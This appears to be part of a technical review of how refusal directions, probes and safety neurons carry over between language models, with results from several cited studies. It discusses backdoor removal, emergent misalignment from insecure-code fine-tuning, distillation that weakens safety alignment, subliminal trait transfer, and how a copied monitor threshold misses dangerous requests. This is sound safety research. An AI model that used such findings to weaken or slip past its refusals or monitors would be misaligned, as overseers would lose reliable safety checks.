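In an early demonstration on safety tasks, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues carried steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, ICML 2025). They tested two tasks: refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). They reported predictable changes in the target models' outputs and proposed using small models to align larger ones. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the study used autoencoder and affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), trained them on each task's own data, and tested models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) also reports that simple linear maps can carry steering vectors.

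Armstrong and colleagues then asked when such transfers work. Their 11 models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Every model served as a source for every other, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They fitted ridge maps on unlabelled prompts and carried three tools:

- The refusal direction, which they added to the target's residual stream, usually halfway through the network.
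- A correctness direction, which scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They built it from 50 questions with known answers.
- A sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative reviews.

For each target model, they chose the lowest of five steering strengths at which the model's own direction made it refuse at least half of 64 harmless prompts. They then added the carried direction at the same strength and counted refusals.

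The table shows how the results depended on the map's data. The first three columns of results give recovery, and the last gives the probe's accuracy. For comparison, the targets' own probes were 89.5% accurate. ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
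| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative recovery means the carried direction chose answers less accurately than the model does without it. For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, and the map had no labels to distinguish them. Adding just 16 of each to the ordinary questions also gave an average recovery of 102%. Of the 500 runs with these small sets, 97% recovered at least 80%, but the weakest recovered only 44%.

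When the map's training data included task prompts, model size and family had almost no effect on how much refusal the transferred directions recovered. Directions from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and directions from Llama-3.1-70B recovered 96% in Llama-3.2-1B. When the training data contained only ordinary questions, average recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B, so the overall average of 54% poorly predicts the result for any one model.

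The test shows that a carried direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, but not that it improves the model's response to dangerous ones. Armstrong and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. They also left out Mistral-7B as a refusal target because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. Recovery was therefore measured only on targets that already refuse harmful prompts and have a working refusal direction of their own, and the company can't assume that its new model is one of them.

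### Coverage explains when a map fails

A map can only learn about directions in which its training data vary. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score, which measures how much of a tool lies in those directions. For a source direction δ, with X again the source activations used to fit the map,

coverage = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

The matrix S multiplies the direction's component along an axis by s / (s + λ), where s is the data's total squared variation along that axis. This factor is close to 1 where the data vary a lot and exactly 0 where they don't vary at all.

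Suppose the map's data vary only along the first axis, and s is much larger than λ on that axis. The direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, then becomes about (0.6, 0), so its coverage is about 0.6 and its larger component is lost. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives (1, 0), which restores the strength but not the lost component.

Armstrong and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error, assuming that a linear relation holds between the two models on the relevant prompts. If θ is the angle between the expected carried direction and the target's own, then

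sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − coverage²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large when the true relation between them shrinks this direction much more than others. In the example, if the two models use identical coordinates, κ is 1 and the limit is 0.8. The true angle between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) has a sine of exactly 0.8, or about 53 degrees.

The map fitted on ordinary questions had an average coverage of 0.88 for the refusal direction. At that coverage, the formula limits the error to about 28 degrees when κ is 1, but gives no limit once κ exceeds about 2.1. Using task prompts raised coverage to 0.995, which lowers the limit to about 6 degrees when κ is 1.

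The score behaved like a threshold. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. Computing the score requires no labels from the target, so the company could use it to decide whether its map needs more prompts. The score is less useful for choosing which old model to use as the source, because for any one set of map data, coverage did not predict which pairs would transfer refusal best.

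To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues replaced some of the target's activations with activations mapped from each source and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67% with ordinary questions alone. The best possible choice would have given 80%.

The format of the prompts matters as well as their topic. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The map was fitted on questions alone, but the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. The company should therefore fit its map on prompts in the same format as those its refusal direction will be used on, including the chat format and any system instructions.

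Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that maps fitted on one kind of reasoning problem fail on another. In the later study, maps fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance in the target model's activations on new prompts from that domain, but on other domains they usually did worse than always predicting the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains did nearly as well on each domain as the map fitted on that domain alone.

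Poor coverage may also explain why steering directions for Bulgarian and Czech failed to transfer from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), even though the two models belong to the same family. The transferred directions reached accuracies of 0.01 for Bulgarian and 0.02 for Czech, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Gemma-2-2B's own directions. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, which would be expected if the map's training data contained little Bulgarian or Czech.

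### Could the target supply its own direction?

Researchers could also use the prompts they fitted the map on to build a new tool directly in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues compared this approach with transferring a tool through the map. To build a tool without labels, they used the axis along which the target's activations varied most.

| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in target without labels | Built in target with labels |
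|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 prompts of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Refusal, 256 prompts of each kind | 102% | 97% | 100% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |

Transferring a refusal direction saves no labelling, because the 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts used to fit the map can also be used to find the refusal direction directly in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues point this out, and they value the result mainly as evidence that the two models have corresponding mechanisms.

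Carrying a detector or direction to another model is more useful when labels are scarce and the concept doesn't stand out in the target's activations. The carried correctness direction for ARC did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. When only 10 labelled reviews were available, the carried sentiment probe was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from them. A company with a few expensive expert judgements about its old model might therefore benefit. But with enough labelled examples, a tool built in the target was as good or better for both correctness and sentiment.

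### When random directions work too

A direction carried over from another model can change behaviour without carrying anything specific. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on insecure code. The fine-tuned models often put code into answers to ordinary questions, which Syed used as a sign of emergent misalignment. For each model, Syed found the direction between the average activations before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted it at the last layer to undo the change.

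Each model's own direction reduced the number of answers containing code by 21 to 51 out of 115. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the reduction depended on the chosen direction. The result for Gemma was borderline.

Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the twelve ordered pairs showed a clear reduction. The largest was from Qwen to Llama, where answers containing code fell from 79 to 33 out of 115. But all six failed the random-direction test, because a random direction of the same length produced at least half as large a reduction as the carried direction. Syed calls the two effects comparable and concludes that linear maps can carry influence between architectures but not targeted control.

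The size of the push may explain much of this. Random directions matched to Llama's own direction changed at most 2 of 115 answers, but random directions matched to those carried into Llama had large effects at the same layer. The carried directions were probably longer, and a long enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every direction the same length.

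Syed's controls were also noisy. From Gemma to Qwen, a random direction failed the test, but a random direction at right angles to the carried one passed. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the carried one, so the two controls are nearly the same test. Their results probably differed by chance, and averaging over many random directions would give a more reliable result.

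The carried directions did better as detectors. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they separated activations from before and after fine-tuning with 72% to 93% accuracy. However, the three results with Gemma as the target were very uncertain, with intervals that ran from 20% or less up to 97%. Syed recommends using the directions to screen unfamiliar models but not to correct them.

### Carrying a direction to a larger model

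A model that can use software tools may refuse a request in words but still make the harmful tool call. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for directions associated with such unsafe calls and carried them from Qwen3.5-9B to a 27B model, from Ministral-3-8B to a 14B model, and from Llama-3.1-8B to a 70B model. They report that the safety interventions transferred successfully.

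They fitted their map using only harmless examples of tool use. They first reduced the source activations to the 256 components that varied most, then fitted a ridge regression between the two models' reduced activations. The map drops any part of the direction outside those 256 components, so it can lose information in the same way as a map with low coverage. But the examples came from the setting where the direction would be used, which may have helped.

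The procedure required a lot of information about the larger model's behaviour. Bonás and colleagues selected the larger model's layer with a probe that predicted unsafe calls, and chose the steering strength on a separate set of 17 scenarios. To do the same, the company would have to run harmful requests through its new model and judge the answers before it could use the transferred direction. The two models in each pair also belong to the same family, so the experiment tests transfer between model sizes more than between designs.

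Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of concepts. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that steering transferred for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and was weaker in smaller ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' own refusal experiments, the two smallest target models, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102%, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer.

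Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, notes that Agarwal summarises steering's effect as a win rate at a chosen strength. The results might differ at other strengths.

### Using several source layers

The maps so far connect one source layer to one target layer, although a target layer may do work that the source spreads over several. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each target layer draw on a weighted mixture of all the source layers:

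mixture for target layer i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × (activations of source layer j)

The weights for each target layer sum to 1, and a small network chooses them separately for each prompt. A second map, shared by all layers, then translates the mixture into the target's coordinates.

They trained this map on about a thousand conversations, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the weight went to source layers at a similar relative depth to the target layer, usually spread across several neighboring layers. For models of similar size, a mapped activation was closest to the correct target activation 83% of the time, compared with 73% when each target layer used only the source layer at the same relative depth. Restricting their map to the single best source layer made it substantially worse.

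The benefit for detectors was smaller. Sudakov and colleagues took a probe that predicts false answers to trivia questions and applied it to another model's activations, after translating them into the probe's space. For a linear map, this is equivalent to carrying the probe to the other model. When the activations came from a model smaller than the probe's original model, which would be the company's situation, the AUC rose from 0.664 with relative depth to 0.693. In the opposite direction, it rose only from 0.654 to 0.658. These scores are too low for a monitor that has to catch most failures with few false alarms.

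### When the map has to carry a fact

Transferring a single direction is much easier than transferring everything a model has computed about a passage. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested the harder task in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*. They gave one model a passage containing the answer to a question, and another model the same passage with the answer blanked out. They then passed some of the first model's internal state to the second and checked whether the second could answer the question.

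This worked between two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second copy's accuracy rose from 18% to 55.5%, without any training, when it could also read the first copy's attention memory, which stores what a model has computed about earlier tokens.

When the first model was GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older model from a different family, passing its information through a fixed linear projection lowered accuracy to 1%, which was worse than passing no information. Training the receiving model to read this information raised accuracy to at most 8%, about the same as when the answer was also blanked out of GPT-Neo's passage. Deng and colleagues report that transferring residual stream activations between families also failed.

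This failure is compatible with the successful transfer of refusal. At middle depth, the linear maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on ordinary questions explained only about 47% of the variance in the target's activations. A refusal direction averages over 128 prompts of each kind, so much of the error on individual prompts can cancel out. A single name or date isn't averaged this way, and it may lie in the part of the activations that the map fails to predict. Depth could also matter, because Deng and colleagues cite *StateBridge* (2026) as a case where an orthogonal map did pass information between different models, using their last layers.

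### Why the results disagree

The best-supported explanation is the data used to train the map. Armstrong and colleagues varied that data while keeping the models, directions and tests the same, and refusal recovery rose from 2% to 102%. The success of Oozeer and colleagues fits this explanation, because they trained their maps on the relevant task.

The type of test probably matters too. Armstrong and colleagues tried to make a model refuse, and random directions almost never produced a refusal. Syed tried to stop models from writing unwanted code, but a model can also stop because something has disrupted it. Disruption can also reduce unsafe tool calls, and Bonás and colleagues sensibly measured performance on legitimate tool use as well. To show that a carried direction suppresses a behaviour, a company therefore needs to compare it with random directions of the same length and check the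 model's performance on ordinary tasks.

Steering strength can also change the result. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, the targets' own directions raised refusals of harmless prompts from a baseline of 2% to 27% at a strength of 0.2 and 66% at 0.4. A carried direction that pointed exactly the right way but had half the effective strength would therefore recover (27 − 2) / (66 − 2), or about 39%, of the effect. When they compared the full range of strengths, recovery was 67% with ordinary questions and 95% with task prompts, a smaller gap than between 54% and 102%.

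Pinto found the same problem when comparing a direction's effect in chat with its effect when the same model acts as a tool-using agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent was 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the steering strength. An engineer who tested only one strength could have concluded that the direction barely worked in the agent or that it worked better there than in chat. The company should measure the carried direction, the new model's own direction and several random ones at a range of strengths, in the setting where it plans to steer the model.

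## Can the weights behind a neuron be moved?

Engineers can copy a neuron's weights exactly if the new network is the old one reimplemented in other software. Copying also works between some closely related models of the same architecture. Between different architectures, engineers have to translate the weights first, and there appears to be no published test of whether a translated neuron still controls refusal.

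### The same network in other software

PyTorch and TensorFlow are frameworks, which are software libraries for building and running neural networks. If the company kept its model and changed only the framework, every neuron would have an exact counterpart. An engineer could confirm this by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing their outputs and the activations of the two hundred refusal neurons.

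In *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations*, Daoudi, Alfonso and Cabot (2025) present a tool that translates a network's code between the two frameworks. They tested it on five networks for images and text, comparing each original with its translation 100 times, using the same random weights and inputs for both. No output differed by more than 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. This is 2⁻²⁴, the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, so the differences look like rounding errors.

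Daoudi and colleagues also trained the original and translated versions separately on the same data, and accuracy differed by up to 2.2 percentage points. This shows only that two training runs reached similar scores, although they take it as further evidence that the versions are equivalent. Separate runs share few individual neurons, so the company would have to copy its trained weights instead of retraining the translated network.

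Other tools convert a network that has already been trained, often through a shared file format called ONNX. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports negligible changes in accuracy for ONNX and larger ones for Apple's CoreML format. Even when accuracy stays the same, the converted network can get different questions wrong.

Converters can also fail without an error message. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, analysed 200 reported problems with ONNX converters and found that 33% of the failures involved models that computed the wrong thing. This figure covers only reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often conversion goes wrong, but it is a good reason to run the comparison every time.

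For a language model, the engineer should first compare the original and converted models' next-token probabilities on the same fixed text. Their generated answers may diverge even when the conversion is correct, because a rounding difference can change the chosen token when two candidates are almost tied.

### Why copying one neuron fails

Suppose two models each have a residual stream with only two numbers. In the source, the first number measures danger and the second pushes the model towards refusal. The target stores the same two signals in the opposite order. A source neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weights (0, 1) reads danger and adds to refusal. The table shows what a neuron with the same weights would do in the target.

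| What the engineer translates | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Effect in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Reads refusal and adds to danger |
| Incoming weights only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Reads danger and adds to danger |
| Outgoing weights only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Reads refusal and adds to refusal |
| Both | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Reads danger and adds to refusal |

Real residual streams differ by more than a swap, so the engineer needs fitted maps: Q and c to turn the target's activations h_B into source activations, and W for the other direction. Incoming weights follow the rule for carrying probes, and outgoing weights the rule for steering directions. A neuron with incoming weights w, constant b and outgoing weights v then becomes

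a = f((w Qᵀ) · h_B + w · c + b)

and adds a × (v W) to the target's residual stream. A gated neuron's second set of incoming weights follows the same rule as w. Because a feed-forward layer reads the residual stream after a normalisation step, the engineer should fit Q and c to the normalised activations.

Errors in the map can matter more for a neuron than for a steering direction. Suppose f turns negative values into zero and a dangerous prompt gives the source neuron an input of 0.2. If the translated sum is too low by 0.3, the transferred neuron receives −0.1 and outputs zero. A steering direction has no such cut-off, because the engineer sets its strength directly.

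The company would also have to decide where to put its two hundred neurons. Replacing existing neurons would remove whatever functions they served in the target model. Widening a layer to fit the new neurons would avoid this, but they would add to any refusal mechanism the target model already had, and it might then refuse too often.

### Moving neurons within one architecture

Neurons can be copied without translation when two models share a parent and their neurons still line up by position. In *NEX*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied safety neurons, copied neurons between variants of Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The instruction variant answers directly, while the thinking variant reasons at length first.

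They began by scoring feed-forward neurons in the thinking variant. They divided its reasoning into blocks of 32 tokens and counted how many neurons became active for the first time in each block. A statistical model then labelled stretches with many new neurons as exploration and stretches with few as exploitation. If a group of neurons first became active during exploration, their scores rose if the next exploitation stretch used that group unusually heavily and fell if it didn't. The scoring didn't require the correct answers to the problems.

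The researchers then replaced the weights of the chosen neurons in the instruction variant with those from the thinking variant. In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying neurons with positive scores raised average reasoning accuracy by 7.77 percentage points, while copying those with negative scores lowered it by 0.13. In the 32-billion-parameter model, copying positive-scoring neurons raised accuracy by 1.99 points, and copying negative-scoring ones lowered it by 0.69.

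This is a harder test than activation patching, which supplies the correct activations at every token, because the copied neurons had to compute their own activations from the instruction variant's inputs. The difference between the two groups shows that the gain depended on which neurons the researchers copied. But the researchers measured only reasoning accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether copied refusal neurons would keep their effect. The much smaller gain in the larger model is another reason for caution.

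In *Neurons Are All You Need*, Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues (2026) present NURESA, a method that tracks each neuron's activity during training and saves the weights of neurons that pass a threshold. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and moved the saved neurons into a fresh copy of the base model. With half the neurons saved, the copy scored 55.8% on a school mathematics test, which they describe as 88% of the fine-tuned model's score. They also report that the copy scored about 1.5 times as high as the base model, which would mean that the transfer recovered only about 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

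The abstract presents this as transfer into an untrained "model instance". The method as described allows transfer only between models of the same architecture, and the experiments test only that, although the paper says elsewhere that transfer works regardless of architecture. Alzagatiti and colleagues are withholding the code until a peer-reviewed journal publishes the work, but researchers can request it.

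### Translating weights between different models

*Transport and Merge* comes closest to moving neurons between architectures. Cui and colleagues wanted to improve small models for particular languages and subjects by adding weights from larger ones. Their method has five steps:

1. Run both models on 2,000 texts from the target's language or subject, and record the activations entering and leaving each weight matrix.
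2. Use optimal transport to match the activations for every pair of layers, with separate plans for inputs and outputs. A further plan decides how much each source layer contributes to each target layer.
3. Translate the source weights on both sides and add up the contributions from the source layers.
4. Choose the 128 target neurons with the highest average activation size in each weight matrix, and blend the translated weights into them.
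5. Optionally, freeze the transferred part and retrain the rest of the target on its own language or subject.

For one pair of layers, the translation in the third step is

translated weights = Q_out × (source weights) × Q_inᵀ

From right to left, Q_inᵀ turns the target's inputs into source inputs, the source weights act on them, and Q_out turns the result into target outputs. This is the same two-sided translation that a single neuron needs. The fourth step is

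new weights = (1 − α) × (old weights) + α × (translated weights)

The researchers call this neuron replacement, but the chosen neurons kept about 85% to 95% of their old weights at the best values of α, which were about 0.05 to 0.15. Larger values made some results worse.

The published formula also appears to omit a rescaling step. Each row of a transport plan adds up to 1/n, so for a 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix, the two plans would shrink the translated weights by a factor of about four million. Unless the code rescales them, which the paper doesn't mention, blending would do little except reduce the chosen neurons' old weights by the fraction α.

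The table gives average test scores in per cent. The Malay averages are calculated from the scores for five subject groups.

| Target's language or subject | Before merging | After merging | After merging and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 41.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | 38.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Cantonese | 25.3 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Thai | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| Finance | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Medicine | 46.3 | 46.2 | 47.9 |

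Merging alone raised the average in five of the six cases, and retraining usually raised it further. The Cantonese gain is hard to interpret because the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the source's knowledge. In the Malay test, which used a 1-billion-parameter target, the average gain after merging and retraining was 4.1 points with a 1-billion-parameter source, 4.8 with an 8-billion one and 5.2 with a 32-billion one. A source no bigger than the target therefore produced about four fifths of the largest gain. Cui and colleagues don't report a control with shuffled neuron matches, which would show whether the correspondence between neurons matters.

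They find that their method does better than ordinary fine-tuning in every domain. But they rescale the scores within each domain, so the comparison doesn't show how much better.

None of these tests measures refusal. The tests of general ability cover science questions and common sense, and scores on them stayed close to the original model's. Cui and colleagues warn that merging could also carry over unsafe behaviour from the source, and recommend evaluating the merged model for safety.

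The method would also need changes before the company could use it for its two hundred neurons. It selects neurons by how active they are in the target, whereas the company's list comes from the source. Each chosen target neuron receives a mixture of many source neurons from several layers, so an engineer couldn't point to where a particular refusal neuron had gone. The company could instead choose its own source neurons and match them using dangerous prompts, but it would then be testing a new method.

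### Keeping part of the old network

Model stitching avoids translating individual weights. An engineer takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freezes both, and trains a connecting layer S between them:

output = late layers of B (S (early layers of A (input)))

Researchers mainly use stitching to compare networks. If a simple connecting layer, S, lets network B complete a task from network A's activations, then those activations contain information that S can convert into a form B can use. *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 stitching study by Yamini Bansal and colleagues as evidence that different architectures develop similar representations.

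If the refusal neurons are in A's early layers, stitching preserves their weights and all the inputs they had during validation. Only the processing after the join is new. But the company would still have to run part of the old model, which reduces the saving it hoped for, and it would lose any refusal neurons in A's later layers.

The connecting layer can also make a result misleading. If the engineer trains it on dangerous prompts and refusals, it may learn to produce refusals itself. The engineer would have to switch off the old neurons in the stitched model to see whether refusal still depends on them.

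### Replacing a network part by part

Subramaniam and colleagues go further and replace every part of the old network, which they call the guide. They swap in one new layer at a time and train it until its activations resemble those of the layer it replaced, as measured by CKA or a method based on nearest neighbours. Each time they add a layer, they continue training the earlier replacements. After replacing every layer, they train the whole new network on the task.

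The table shows the results with CKA. It gives accuracy for the image models, where higher is better, and perplexity for the language models, where lower is better. The last column is for new networks trained directly with the same amount of compute.

| Guide and new network | Guide | Converted, trained guide | Converted, untrained guide | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a network without convolutions | 69.7% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
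| DINOv2 to a network without attention | 81.0% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 to a recurrent network | 37.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 119.4 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 28.0 |

The converted networks did much better than those trained directly in the first and fourth cases, although none matched its guide. The recurrent network is a large change of architecture because it replaces attention with layers that pass information from one token to the next.

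Results with untrained guides suggest that little of this benefit comes from what the guide learned. In the first case, an untrained guide provided 94% of the improvement over direct training. An untrained network has no refusal neurons to pass on. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that the method transfers useful tendencies built into the guide's architecture, which make the new network easier to train.

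When the researchers fitted each recurrent layer separately to the guide's activations and then assembled the layers, perplexity was 100.9, twice as high as when they trained the replacements together. Each layer had trained on inputs from the guide, but in the finished network it received slightly different inputs from the other new layers.

Even a perfect CKA score wouldn't show that the new layers had kept the company's individual neurons. The final training on the task can also change the layers again. The company could therefore use this method to build a new model, but it would have to search for the new model's refusal neurons from scratch.

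### Does distillation preserve safety?

Distillation transfers behaviour without trying to transfer neurons. A student model learns to imitate a teacher, either by training on text the teacher has written or by matching the teacher's probabilities for the next token. In the second case, the training loss at each token is often

loss = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum covers every possible next token. The loss is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

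Stitching keeps some of the old neurons, and part-by-part replacement at least compares internal activations. Ordinary distillation compares only outputs, so the student can reach the same answer with entirely different neurons. Distillation also needs a trained teacher, since an untrained one has no useful behaviour to imitate.

The main safety risk is that the loss covers only the training prompts. If these contain no dangerous requests, the loss doesn't reward the student for refusing them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation usually check whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities, but not whether it keeps properties such as safety.

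Recent tests show that distillation can make a student model less safe. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student trained on a medical model's answers was less safe than both its teacher and its own base model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) started with students that already refused harmful requests. In several model families, distillation on harmless tasks improved the students' performance on those tasks but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text placed around each training example, made the problem worse. All the experiments trained small additions to the students' weights, so the size of the effect could differ when a developer trains every weight.

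Distillation can preserve refusal better when the developer trains for it. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it rejects even nearly all harmless requests. The researchers report that their students learned the teacher's safety behaviour without this fault, which they tested for by giving 805 harmless instructions to students built from four base models. This is encouraging for a company that wants a safe new model, but the method requires new safety training and doesn't preserve the old neurons.

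A student can also pick up traits that its training text doesn't visibly contain. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* describes a 2025 experiment in which students acquired a modified teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. So the company can't judge what a student has learned just by reading the training examples.

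### Converting attention to Mamba

Some distillation methods keep much of the teacher's network, which could matter more to the company. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) replaces only a transformer's attention, because distilling directly from a transformer to a Mamba model often loses performance. The method first trains linear attention, a simpler form of attention, to imitate the original. It then initializes a Mamba-based module with the resulting weights and trains the whole model further.

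The new model starts with the teacher's feed-forward layers unchanged. If the company's two hundred neurons are in those layers, they initially keep their weights and positions. No other method described here gives feed-forward neurons as good a start in a different architecture. But further training can change them, and they now receive information from the new modules that replace the original attention layers. Any safety neurons in those attention layers are lost.

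*Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) shows why the attention neurons can't simply be copied from a transformer to Mamba. In a transformer, vectors called queries and keys determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Mamba has no table of these connections. Instead, two quantities, B and C, control what enters its state and what the model reads from it. The method trains small networks to translate B and C into the transformer's attention space, then trains the Mamba model to match the transformer there. The translation is approximate, and the two models can have different numbers of layers.

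No one appears to have published a test of whether refusal survives a conversion from attention to Mamba. The company could run one by switching off the retained neurons in the converted model, with random neurons as a control. If refusals fell about as much as they did in the old model, that would be direct evidence that the retained neurons still controlled refusal.

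## Why can a well-matched neuron fail to preserve validated behaviour?

A match shows only that two neurons respond similarly to the inputs an engineer chose. Whether the new model refuses the right requests also depends on thresholds, which individual prompts it gets right, and how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. All of these can change even when the neurons still match well.

### A threshold on the wrong scale

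Suppose the target neuron's activation b follows the source neuron's activation a exactly:

b = 0.5a + 0.3

The new neuron's activation is 0.5a + 0.3, where a is the old neuron's activation, so the two are perfectly correlated. In the old model, the company's monitor raised an alarm when a exceeded 2.0. If an engineer copies that threshold unchanged, the new monitor raises an alarm only when 0.5a + 0.3 exceeds 2.0, or a exceeds 3.4. It misses every request for which a lies between 2.0 and 3.4. The correct threshold is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3, or 1.3.

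Activations can differ greatly in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much residual streams vary among texts of the same class, such as positive reviews. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so typical deviations were more than 600 times as large in Gemma. Suitable steering strengths also differ between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) transferred steering vectors to other models and reset the step size for each one.

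Recalibration can't fix an imperfect match, and imperfections matter most at extreme activations, where monitors operate. Suppose the source and target neurons' activations have a correlation of 0.9 and jointly follow a normal distribution. If the engineer sets each neuron's threshold to flag the top 1% of prompts, the target neuron would flag only a little over half of the prompts that the source neuron flags.

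### The same average on different prompts

Suppose the company tests both models on 100 dangerous prompts. The old model refuses prompts 1 to 90, and the new one refuses prompts 11 to 100. Both refuse 90%, but the new model answers ten prompts that the old one refused. If all ten are about poisons, the new model has a serious gap that doesn't show up in its refusal rate. Recovery can miss such a gap too, because it compares average effects.

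In general, if the models refuse shares p and q of the prompts, the share on which they differ can lie anywhere between

|p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

When both models refuse 90% of prompts, they can differ on anywhere from 0% to 20% of prompts, so the example is the worst case. If their refusals were independent, they would differ on 18%.

A negative flip is an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the term for image classifiers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classification even after very slight changes in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some language-model updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better overall.

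Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within model families. The table shows their results on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, except for the last column, which gives the flip rate on school mathematics problems where the model has to write out its answer.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's correct answers | Wrong after the update | Flip rate | Flip rate in mathematics |
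|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% | 4.9% |

Even the Gemma update, which raised accuracy by 14 points, lost about a quarter of the old model's correct answers. Some of those answers were probably guesses, since none of the old models got more than 42% of the questions right. Guessing rarely helps on the mathematics problems, and flip rates there were mostly much lower.

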